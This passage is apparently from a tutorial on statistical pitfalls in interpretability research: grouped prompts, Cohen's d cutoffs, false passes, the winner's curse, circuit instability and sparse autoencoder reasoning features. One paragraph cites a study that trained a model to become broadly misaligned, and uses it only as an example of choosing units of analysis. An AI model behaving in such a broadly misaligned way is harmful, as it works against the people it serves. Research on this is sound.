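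In an ablation experiment, *r* is the correlation between the drops in score, not between the raw scores. If one template is much harder than another but removing the head lowers scores equally on both, the difference in difficulty has little effect on the estimate. The problem arises when removing the head lowers scores more on some templates than on others.

The error is easy to miss because grouping hardly affects d. Suppose the mean drop over the 1,000 prompts is 0.1 nats with a standard deviation of 1.0, so d is 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.04 to 0.16 nats, and the researcher could be fairly sure that the head has some effect. If *r* is 0.1, the standard error is about 4.6 times as large. With only five templates, the interval also extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −0.30 to 0.50 nats.

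Whether the researcher needs this correction depends on the claim. *GYROval* cites work showing that the need to adjust for groups depends on how researchers sample and assign their data, and that correlation within groups isn't enough to require it. The researcher can treat the five templates as fixed if the claim covers only them, but if it covers ordinary English sentences, the templates are the runs and *n* is five. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections for grouped data also become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups, so they can't fully solve the problem in a study with five.

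Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Nadaf trained a model in a way that made it broadly misaligned, and a second model judged 27.7% of its 2,100 answers to be misaligned. Many answers shared a prompt, so Nadaf treated prompts rather than answers as the independent units and reported an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. With 2,100 independent answers, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%. The reported interval is about as wide as one from 170 independent answers.

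Overlapping data can cause the same problem even without templates. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05. The study reported effect sizes at a coarser level instead.

### Two demonstrations with tokens and sentences

Bogdan, whose school-lunch example appeared earlier, tested how closely tokens from the same response resemble one another. Bogdan had a small reasoning model answer 50 exam questions and recorded the activity in one layer at every token, which gave over 10,000 data points. A simple classifier trained on four-fifths of the tokens identified which response each remaining token came from with over 90% accuracy, compared with about 2% for guessing. Bogdan thought this was suspiciously high and tried another type of classifier, which still reached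 65%.

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict from the model's activity whether its answer will be wrong. If tokens from each response appear in both the training data and the test data, the classifier can learn to recognise the 50 responses and remember which were wrong. It would then score very well without having learned anything about errors in general. Keeping all of a response's tokens on the same side of the split prevents this. As a quick solution to a similar problem, Bogdan kept only one data point from each response.

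In the other demonstration, Bogdan and colleagues used correlation to compare two estimates of how strongly each sentence in a model's written reasoning influences later sentences. They had 20 responses, each of which gave between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs of estimates. Pooling all the pairs would have produced a correlation over more than 100,000 points and a tiny p-value.

Bogdan points out that pooling data points across responses can overstate the evidence. If the two methods agreed in 11 responses and disagreed in the other nine, the split would be close to what chance would give (p = 0.82). But if each response contributed 10,000 points, the pooled analysis would count 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, which is about 45 standard errors from an even split. Bogdan and colleagues instead calculated one correlation per response and found that 18 of the 20 were positive. If the responses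 are independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 2,500 attempts, so this analysis still gave strong evidence.

### How much causal scores vary

A component's effect can vary from prompt to prompt, which matters when researchers look for a circuit, a set of connections between components that together produce a behaviour. They usually score each connection by its causal effect on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied how much the results vary at each step.

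They first calculated exact scores by intervening on every connection separately for every input. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so this took too much compute for larger models. They used two tasks, the one with two names from earlier and one that involves completing a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often close to half its mean. Most researchers use faster methods that estimate each effect from the output's sensitivity to small changes. With one of these, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

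The paired d was often about 2 for exact scores and below 1 for approximate scores. The same connection could therefore pass a cutoff of 0.8 on its exact score and fail on its approximate one. A d of 2 also makes the exact scores look less volatile than Méloux and colleagues suggest, since averaging such a score over 100 independent inputs would give a standard error of only 5% of the effect.

The circuits themselves were less stable. Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling, which imitates collecting new data by drawing prompts at random from the existing dataset and allowing repeats. They created 100 such datasets and searched for a circuit in each. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the two tasks above and a third about matching verbs to subjects. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share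 divided by the number in at least one of them.

The average Jaccard index was 0.56, the value for two circuits of equal size that share about 72% of their connections. The averages ranged from 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verbs, where every resample gave the same circuit, to 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on years.

Newly generated prompts gave a higher average, 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. This is slightly odd, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, so it has less variety than a new dataset of the same size. If so, the bootstrap average of 0.56 exaggerates how much a circuit would change if someone repeated the study with new prompts.

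Changing the method had larger effects than changing the data. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the years task, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. Across 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small with different settings, 464 connections appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with how much the circuit's error rate varies. They also want researchers to justify their settings, try others, and vary the strength of the intervention. They tentatively suggest a minimum average index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on verbs meets it. They acknowledge that the index counts every connection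 equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly if its less important connections keep changing.

### When two analysts disagree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether competent analysts who made different but defensible choices would reach the same conclusion about a model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence. Mahale planned the analysis in advance, took every option from published code, and combined the options for seven choices, including the ablation method, the metric and the size threshold, into 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the task with two names.

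A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Only 7,561 analyses produced a statement, because the threshold rule accepted no circuit in the others. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers and involves many components. The next most common (28.5%) was that it occurs in the late layers and involves a few components.

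In this study, the random seed determined which prompts the analysis used. Holding it fixed reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.09 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for holding the metric fixed. A researcher who ran one analysis with five seeds would have obtained consistent results and missed almost all of the disagreement.

Circuit size accounts for much of the 73.2%. The circuits contained from 10 to 10,000 connections, and when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27.5%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the methods disagreed less than they would by chance. Size also helps explain why the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04. A circuit of 10 connections can't score above 0.001 against one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it.

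Mahale did not calculate p-values across the analyses because the analyses came from a planned grid and were not an independent sample. Thousands of analyses can show how much a conclusion depends on method, but the study still covers only one model and one task. Mahale says the result at larger scales is unknown.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Circuits that look different might still describe the same computation. If a model can route information along several paths, a search method may keep one path on one dataset and a different path on another, and neither circuit would be wrong.

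Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task much like Huang's in five Pythia models and varied how common the words in the prompts were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they drew three datasets and searched for a circuit in each, which gave 75 circuits. The average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits ranged from about 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and on whether the two circuits came from the same band.

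They then tested whether the differences mattered, for example whether connections found only in the circuits for rare words helped mainly with rare words. Connections found in only one condition helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the one where they were found. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three datasets from the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other datasets.

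To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules. Depending on the first token of the prompt, a model had to either copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

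They also repeated the main tests on verb agreement. Circuits from the same dataset share data, so they compared the real results only with shuffles of the circuit labels within each dataset. With three circuits in each of three datasets, there are 216 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/216, or about 0.005. One of the five models reached that minimum, with an advantage of about two percentage points for circuits tested on their own frequency band. The advantages in the other four were small and were not significant after correction for testing five models.

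Mahale argues that this work can't explain the disagreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*. If two circuits describe the same mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale's circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but almost all of this agreement would occur by chance given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

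This is a reasonable test, but the low kappa may partly reflect poor circuits. Accuracy in Mahale's study ranged from about 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If a circuit counts as right when it ranks the correct name above the other, 51% is about chance, and two circuits at chance won't make the same mistakes. At 95%, there are few mistakes to compare. Makou and colleagues first checked that their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, apart from two in the smallest model.

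The two studies therefore seem compatible. Different circuits can be interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism if they work well and were found with the same method. If the method also varies, some of the circuits may describe different things, or may not describe the model at all. Either way, a claim that a particular connection is causal is fragile, because an equally good circuit may leave it out. A claim about what the model computes is more likely to hold up, particularly if the researcher has tested each circuit on the data that produced the others.

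Sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but that together they covered much the same set of directions each time. A claim about one such feature would probably not hold after the autoencoder is retrained, though a claim about the whole set might.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a stable average can be far from the effect on some prompts. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.6 nats on 80 prompts and raises it by 0.4 nats on another 20. The mean drop is 0.4 nats, the standard deviation is also about 0.4, and the paired d is about 1.0. The head passes a cutoff of 0.8 even though ablating it raises the log-probability of the correct answer on a fifth of the prompts.

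Averaging in batches makes the reversal even harder to see. If each run is the average of 25 prompts drawn at random from this mixture, d rises to about 5 and almost every batch shows a clear drop, so the researcher would have no reason from these results to look for prompts with the opposite effect.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short research note, describes two real cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the task with two names when the researchers averaged over all prompts, but its activity showed that it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. In the second, a steering experiment on questions about gun rights, the average result rose smoothly as the steering became stronger, but a significant fraction of individual prompts moved in the opposite direction.

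The note suggests reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean, and checking how much of the variance comes from a suspected factor such as the order of the names. It also warns against removing awkward prompts until the variance looks small, since a researcher could produce almost any result that way. A simpler addition would be the percentage of prompts on which the effect has the expected sign, which can't be determined from the mean or d. In the example above, it is 80%.

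## How often a cutoff gives the wrong verdict when runs are few

Even if every run is independent and varies in the right way, a few runs give only a rough estimate of d, so some verdicts will be wrong by chance. Long-established statistical formulas give the frequency of these errors under the rule "call a component causal if the observed d is at least 0.8". The observed d is the value from the runs at hand, while the true d is the value that an unlimited number of runs would give.

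The calculations below assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions. Except in paired comparisons, they use two separate groups of equal size, one with the component intact and one with it ablated.

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what "causal" means. A component with a true d of 0.3 should pass if "causal" means having any effect at all, but fail if it means having a true d of at least 0.8. With few runs, the cutoff is unreliable under either definition, and adding runs helps only under the second.

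### How precisely a few runs measure d

For two groups of *n* runs each, the standard error of d is approximately

$$SE(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4(n-1)}}$$

This is the equal-group version of a formula that *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) traces back to Hedges. The first term comes from uncertainty about the two means, and the second from uncertainty about the standard deviation. With five runs per group and a d of 0.8, the terms are 0.40 and 0.04, and the square root of their sum is 0.66.

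The approximation is too optimistic when runs are very few. Gross and Möller (2023), in *Some Additional Remarks on Statistical Properties of Cohen's d from Linear Regression*, give an exact formula, along with a method for calculating a confidence interval. For a d of 0.8, the results are:

| Runs per group | Approximate standard error | Exact standard error | 95% interval around an observed d of 0.8 |
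|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.27 | −0.93 to 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.78 | −0.52 to 2.07 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 to 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.51 to 1.09 |

With three runs per group, the standard error of d is larger than the cutoff. An observed d of 0.8 from five runs per group is compatible with a huge effect, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take more than 200 runs per group.

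### Testing 144 heads that do nothing

Suppose that none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small has any effect on some behaviour, and that a researcher tests them all. To find how many will pass, the researcher can convert the cutoff into a t-statistic, which for two equal groups is

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With five runs per group, a d of 0.8 corresponds to a t of 0.8 × √2.5, or 1.26. A head with no effect has a 12.1% chance of exceeding that value, based on the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. Across 144 such heads, the rule would wrongly classify about 17 as causal.

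The calculation for paired runs is the same, except that t is d√*n* and there are *n* − 1 degrees of freedom:

| Runs (per group, or pairs) | Chance that a head with no effect passes, two groups | Expected passes out of 144 | Chance with paired runs | Expected passes out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.1% | 28 | 15.0% | 22 |
| 5 | 12.1% | 17 | 7.4% | 11 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

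The paired rule produces fewer false passes, but it passes real effects that are much smaller in nats, because the paired d is usually larger for the same drop.

Hedges' correction for small samples helps only a little. With two groups, it reduces the 28 heads to about 21 and the 17 heads to about 14. If the researcher ignores the sign of d and counts any value beyond 0.8 in either direction, the false passes double, to about 55 heads with three runs per group and 35 with five. (*Simulations for Meta-analysis of Magnitude Measures* (2023) gives the exact distribution of d without its sign, which is the usual distribution folded over at zero.)

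The head with the highest d would look very convincing. If the 144 estimates are independent, the largest has about an even chance of exceeding 2.1 with five runs per group, which is above the value labeled "huge" in the extended version of Cohen's scale. A researcher will probably compare every head with the same intact runs, so the errors will be correlated. If those runs happen to score unusually well, every head will seem to matter. The expected number of false passes stays at 17, but the actual number will vary more from one experiment to the next.

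The same arithmetic applies to p-values. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at a threshold of 0.05, which produce about three false positives even when there is no real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem in BERT, an early language model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 study used BERT with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it and tested many combinations of layer and direction for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some reached p < 0.05.

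The researchers point out that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove these results, but that other false findings in random networks are harder to remove. Some papers already use such corrections. For example, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selected 129 features with a method designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

Retesting the heads that pass also helps a great deal. If the researcher gives the 17 false positives five fresh runs per group, about two will pass again, and with 20 fresh runs per group probably none will. Huang used this approach with far more data. The order of the 144 heads was almost the same on the selection prompts and the held-out ones, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so chance seems to have played little part in the selection. (Huang tried only one way of splitting the prompts.)

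### What changes as runs are added

Most real components probably have some effect, so it is also useful to know how often the rule passes components with different true values of d:

| True d | 3 runs per group | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 12% | 0.8% | Almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 24% | 7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 34% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 63% | 73% | 91% |
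| 2.0 | 93% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With three runs per group, a component with a true d of 1.0 is only about three times as likely to pass the cutoff as one that has no effect, so passing or failing is weak evidence of whether a component has an effect.

A component whose true d is exactly 0.8 passes a cutoff of 0.8 about half the time, however many runs the researcher adds. More runs narrow the spread of the estimates, but the estimates stay centred on the cutoff, so about half still fall on each side. A researcher who expects a d of 0.8 and uses 0.8 as the cutoff will therefore miss the expected effect about half the time. Two researchers who test the same component will also disagree about half the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

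For other components, adding runs eventually makes the verdict match whether the true d is above or below 0.8. A component with a true d of 0.3 passes 24% of the time with five runs per group but almost never with 100. A component that passes in a pilot study and fails in a larger one may still have a real effect, which the pilot overestimated by chance. A researcher who sees only the two verdicts might wrongly conclude that the component has no effect.

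A component can also be essential on some prompts and still fail the cutoff however many runs are added. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) shows that very different patterns can produce the same average effect, including one where the effect is usually zero but occasionally large. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1 nat on a quarter of prompts and does nothing on the rest. The mean drop is 0.25 nats, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the true paired d is 0.58. A drop of 5 nats on the same prompts would give the same d, because the mean and the standard deviation would both be five times as large. A head that has the same effect whenever it is active, and none otherwise, must be active on at least 39% of prompts to reach a paired d of 0.8.

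*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) includes an effect that would have passed a cutoff by luck. The study tested whether notes on past incidents improved the score of an AI agent that repaired faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. For one kind of fault, three runs per condition suggested an improvement of 0.17. With 20 runs per condition the improvement was 0.091, and in a rerun with 40 the notes seemed to lower the score by 0.031. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation from the 20-run experiment, about 0.16, gives d values of roughly 1.1, 0.6 and −0.2. The notes would have passed a cutoff of 0.8 only in the smallest experiment.

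For another fault, the measured improvement was 0.41 with three runs, but the two conditions scored the same with 40. Odmark and colleagues conclude that their early results overstated effects about threefold, and they now use at least 20 runs per condition. Even 20 may be too few, because for a third fault the improvement was 0.058 in one experiment with 20 runs and 0.109 in a later one. The estimate from three runs was 0.11, so it could have been about right.

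Small samples can also hide effects. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied whether an automatic grader tends to make the same mistake on several answers to one question. For one category of question, the estimated correlation between errors was 0 after 29 groups of answers and 0.66 after 243. The researchers therefore report results only for categories with at least 100 groups.

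A "not causal" verdict from a few runs is weak evidence that the component does nothing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects language models that grade other models' work, found that 13 of its 20 comparisons on one task had too little data to detect an effect as large as the one reported. The researchers warn that a small estimate from such a comparison does not show that the effect is small.

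### Why effects that pass tend to be too large

A component with a true d of 0.3 can pass a cutoff of 0.8 only if its observed d is at least about 2.7 times the true value. This is the winner's curse, in which effects that researchers select for being large are, on average, overestimates. It can happen without any dishonesty, because each estimate may be fair by itself, but researchers follow up and publish the ones that happened to come out high.

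Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, distinguish two errors that low power causes. A type M (magnitude) error is an estimate that is much too large. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. To calculate either, a researcher must assume a plausible true effect based on outside evidence, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

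Gelman and Carlin discuss a study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The standard error was 8.1 points, and the result was significant (p = 0.035). But support for Barack Obama had varied by only 7 points during the election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin thought 2 points was about the largest plausible effect. If the true difference was 2 points, a study of this design would reach significance only 6% of the time. Its significant estimates would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

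Even a study with thousands of people can exaggerate an effect or get its sign wrong if the true effect is small enough. One study of 2,972 respondents reported that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Other research suggests that such differences are well under 1 point. If the true difference was 0.3 points, statistically significant results would be about 25 times too large, and about 40% of them would have the wrong sign.

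Statistically significant estimates exaggerate the true effect enough to be a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become common below about 10%. At 80% power, which requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average and almost never have the wrong sign.

A cutoff in d creates the same problem as a significance threshold, because it also selects the large estimates. For a component with a true d of 0.3:

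| Runs per group | Chance of passing | Average observed d when it passes | Exaggeration ratio | Share of passes with the wrong sign, if the rule ignores sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.63 | 5.4 | 27% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.29 | 4.3 | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 0.96 | 3.2 | 0.7% |

With three runs per group, more than a quarter of the passes would lead the researcher to say that a component helps when it hurts, or the reverse. More runs almost eliminate this error, and they also make such a component rarely pass. But they can't bring the exaggeration ratio below 2.7, because an estimate must be at least 2.7 times the true effect to pass.

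Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, explains that medical researchers may use the inflated effect from a small trial to plan a larger one, recruit too few patients, and then conclude that the effect failed to replicate. The same could happen in interpretability research. A researcher who observes a d of 1.29 and wants an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in a follow-up would plan 11 runs per group. If the true d is 0.3, that follow-up has about a 10% chance of reaching p < 0.05, and the researcher would have needed about 175 runs per group for an 80% chance.

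Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he does not typically use these calculations because he prefers to avoid summarising results by statistical significance. The same objection applies to a cutoff in d. A researcher who reports the estimates and intervals for all 144 heads gives readers no reason to focus only on those whose estimates came out large by chance.

### Adding a p-value or requiring the same sign

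A researcher could make the rule stricter by also requiring p < 0.01. With 23 runs per group, a d of 0.8 gives a t of 2.71, just above the 2.69 required in a two-sided test. With fewer runs, the p-value requirement is harder to meet than the 0.8 cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't affect the verdict. The observed d must be at least 2.12 with five runs per group and at least 3.76 with three. With more than 23 runs per group, the cutoff is the harder requirement.

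The stricter rule greatly reduces false passes, so a pass is better evidence that some effect exists. With up to 22 runs per group, a head with no effect passes in the expected direction only 0.5% of the time, so fewer than one of 144 such heads is expected to pass. But the rule also misses most real effects when runs are few. With five per group, a component with a true d of 0.8 passes only 6% of the time, compared with 51% under the cutoff alone. The winner's curse also gets worse, which makes the reported size even less trustworthy. With five runs per group, a component with a true d of 0.3 now passes only if its estimate is at least seven times too large.

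Another simple requirement is that the effect has the same sign in every run. This makes sense when each run compares the intact and ablated model on the same prompt. If a head has no effect and positive and negative differences are equally likely, three runs will all be positive one time in eight. Out of 144 such heads, about 18 would have positive differences in all three runs by chance.

Requiring a positive difference in every run, in addition to the cutoff in d, hardly helps with three runs because the two requirements largely overlap. Three positive differences always give a paired d above 0.57, and often one above 0.8. Requiring both lowers the chance of a false pass only from 15% to about 12%, or from 22 heads to 17. The combination helps more with five runs, which are all positive by chance only one time in 32, so at most four or five heads would pass instead of 11.

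Requiring every run to have the expected sign becomes far too strict when there are many runs. If the true paired d is 0.8, about 79% of runs have the expected sign, so three runs will all have it 49% of the time, five runs 30% of the time, and 20 runs less than 1% of the time. A researcher with 20 runs would do better to report the percentage with the expected sign.

### Stopping early and reporting the best result

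The error rates so far assume that the researcher chose the number of runs in advance and tested each component in only one way. Suppose instead that the researcher checks d after three runs per group, stops if it has reached 0.8, and otherwise continues to five and then to 20. A component with no effect then has between a 19% and a 32% chance of falsely passing. The lower bound is the chance of passing at the first check, and the upper bound is the sum of the chances at the three checks. With a single check at 20 runs per group, the chance would be 0.8%.

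Whether the final report says that the component passed with three runs or with 20, a reader can't tell how many times the researcher checked. Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, because the researcher stops when the estimate is high. Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments whom varunprajan quotes in *A graphical exploration of power, type S, and type M errors*, says that this exaggeration, known as the winner's curse, can come from low power or from repeated tests. Collecting more data after an unclear result is not wrong in itself, and some statistical methods allow continuous checking, but a fixed cutoff in d does not adjust for it.

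Reporting the best of several conditions has a similar effect. A researcher might try five layers, or several combinations of metric and ablation method, and report whichever gives the largest d. If each has a 12.1% chance of a false pass and they are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.121)^5 \approx 0.47$$

With three runs per group, the chance is 65%. Conditions that share prompts or runs are not independent, so the real figures would usually be lower. But five is a small number of conditions to try. Mahale found that evidence about circuits does not hold under defensible changes to the analysis, so a researcher who tries more such changes will have more results to choose from.

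Researchers can reduce wrong verdicts by reporting how many conditions they tried and confirming the best one on new data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, a promising estimate from the data used for selection did not hold up afterwards. Researchers can also choose the cutoff itself after seeing results. *JudgeSense* treats changes of less than 0.02 as too small to matter, and discloses that its researchers chose this value after seeing the results for the first model they tested.

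### When a few runs are enough

Some interventions have such large effects that a few runs are enough. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), researchers changed the activity of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model along a direction that separated numbers by how many digits they had. In layer 5, this changed the model's confidence in number comparisons by 0.621, while ten random directions changed it by an average of 0.009. Another hundred random directions seem very unlikely to overturn this result. In layer 27, the chosen direction still had about 12 times the effect of the random ones, but its effect was only 0.010, so a large ratio doesn't guarantee a large effect.

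*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) also got clear results from its main scan of a model's layers, which used at most ten test cases. The researchers had found that one kind of evidence in the prompt suppressed the model's response to another. They copied activity from a run without the suppressing evidence into a run with it, and scored the result so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the suppression disappeared completely. The average scores were between 1.01 and 1.04 in the earliest four layers, and the score was exactly 0 in a later layer. A second random seed gave the same pattern. Ten cases are enough to distinguish 1 from 0, but they can't show whether the pattern holds for very different prompts.

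For rules based on d, it is possible to calculate how large an effect has to be:

| Runs per group | True d that passes a cutoff of 0.8 at least 95% of the time | Observed d that puts the whole 95% interval above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

Three runs per group are therefore enough to detect an effect reliably if its true d is above about 2.2, and five are enough if it is above about 1.9. Averaging each run over hundreds of prompts makes values this high easier to reach, as in the earlier example with five retrained models, where d was 4.0. Pairing runs also helps. The drop Huang measured for the selected copying heads corresponds to a paired d of roughly 1.3, and an effect of that size would pass on five prompts about 85% of the time.

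Researchers don't know the true d in advance. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor planning a coronavirus drug trial with 126 patients, enough to detect a 25-percentage-point improvement in survival. The doctor was confident that the drug would have a large effect if it worked at all, and so saw no need to be able to detect a 10-point improvement. Gelman and colleagues reply that a drug that saves some patients and does nothing for others could easily have a much smaller average effect. The same is true of a component that matters only on some prompts.

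The last column of the table avoids this problem because it uses the observed d, so the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about the size of the true value beforehand. If five runs per group give a d of 3, the researcher can be fairly confident that the true value is above 0.8, but if they give a d of 1, more runs are needed.

These figures apply to a single component that the researcher chose in advance. In a search through all 144 heads, keeping the expected number of false passes to 0.05 would require a higher cutoff, about 3.4 with five runs per group or about 1.2 with 20.

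## Why a large effect may not show a causal role

With enough runs, a researcher can establish that an effect is large, but the effect may still have nothing to do with the causal role the researcher has in mind. More runs only make the estimate of that misleading quantity more precise. The risk is greatest when the effect size doesn't come from an intervention on the model.

### Features that seem to detect reasoning

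Researchers often look for the sparse autoencoder features behind a behaviour by comparing texts that show the behaviour with texts that don't. They measure how active each feature is on both sets and take the features with the largest effect size (d) as candidates. But d only measures the association between a feature and a kind of text. The feature may play no part in producing the behaviour, or may respond to something that tends to accompany it.

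In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues tested this method on six models. They took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activity in each passage. They ranked the features by d and kept the top 100. Across 14 main configurations of model, layer and dataset, the average d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, as mentioned earlier.

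Written reasoning is full of stock phrases, such as "wait", "let's break this down" and "first, I need to". A feature that responds only to such phrases would also have a large d. To check for this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A feature that tracks reasoning shouldn't respond much to three stray words in a passage about something else. They compared 500 passages with the insertion to 500 without it, calculated a new d for the change in the feature's activity, and labelled the feature using Cohen's values:

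| d from inserting tokens | p-value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | Below 0.01 | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| Below 0.2, or any d with a high p-value | 0.05 or above | Context-dependent |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidate features responded to a few inserted tokens across 22 configurations. That range fits the 14 main configurations, but the range for all 22 is 43% to 96%. Both ranges include features that barely responded, because a Cohen's d of 0.2 was enough to count as a response. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by 92%. Only 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations reached 0.8. The result is much weaker for the two older Gemma 2 models, where no more than six features per configuration reached 0.8.

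Each label also depends on the strongest of eight ways of inserting tokens, such as putting three at the start of the passage, scattering them through it, or adding a three-token phrase. Picking the best of eight results could inflate the count, but 500 passages per condition give d a standard error of only about 0.06. A feature that ignored the tokens completely would reach 0.2 with any one method less than 0.1% of the time, so eight attempts would wrongly label fewer than one such feature in 100. Features near a boundary are more vulnerable. If a feature's true d were 0.15 for every method, it would reach 0.2 about 21% of the time with one method, and about 86% of the time with eight if their errors were independent. (The methods share the same ordinary passages, so the real figure would be lower.)

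The count is the share of features that at least one kind of insertion can activate. This is reasonable for a test meant to refute a claim, because a true reasoning feature shouldn't respond to any kind of insertion. Using a single method would lower the count, though perhaps only slightly, since in the one configuration with a breakdown by method, putting tokens at the start was the strongest method for about 70% of features.

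A bigger weakness is that Ma and colleagues don't describe a matched control that inserts random tokens. They record a feature's highest activity in each passage, so inserting any token could raise the recorded value. Averages may also overstate how closely the inserted tokens resemble real reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised average activity from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for reasoning text. The median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 for reasoning text, so a minority of very strong responses probably accounts for most of the similarity in averages.

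Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, test the features that didn't respond to tokens by guessing what each one detects and writing counterexamples. It had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that activated the feature strongly and paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive. One feature that responded to step-by-step planning also responded to advice for hikers on crossing a mountain pass. None of the 248 features in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

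This second result is harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues deliberately made their criteria strict, and a persistent adversary could probably find counterexamples for many features that researchers consider well understood. Running the same procedure on features for simpler concepts, such as a language or a topic, would show how often any feature passes.

### Why stock phrases might win

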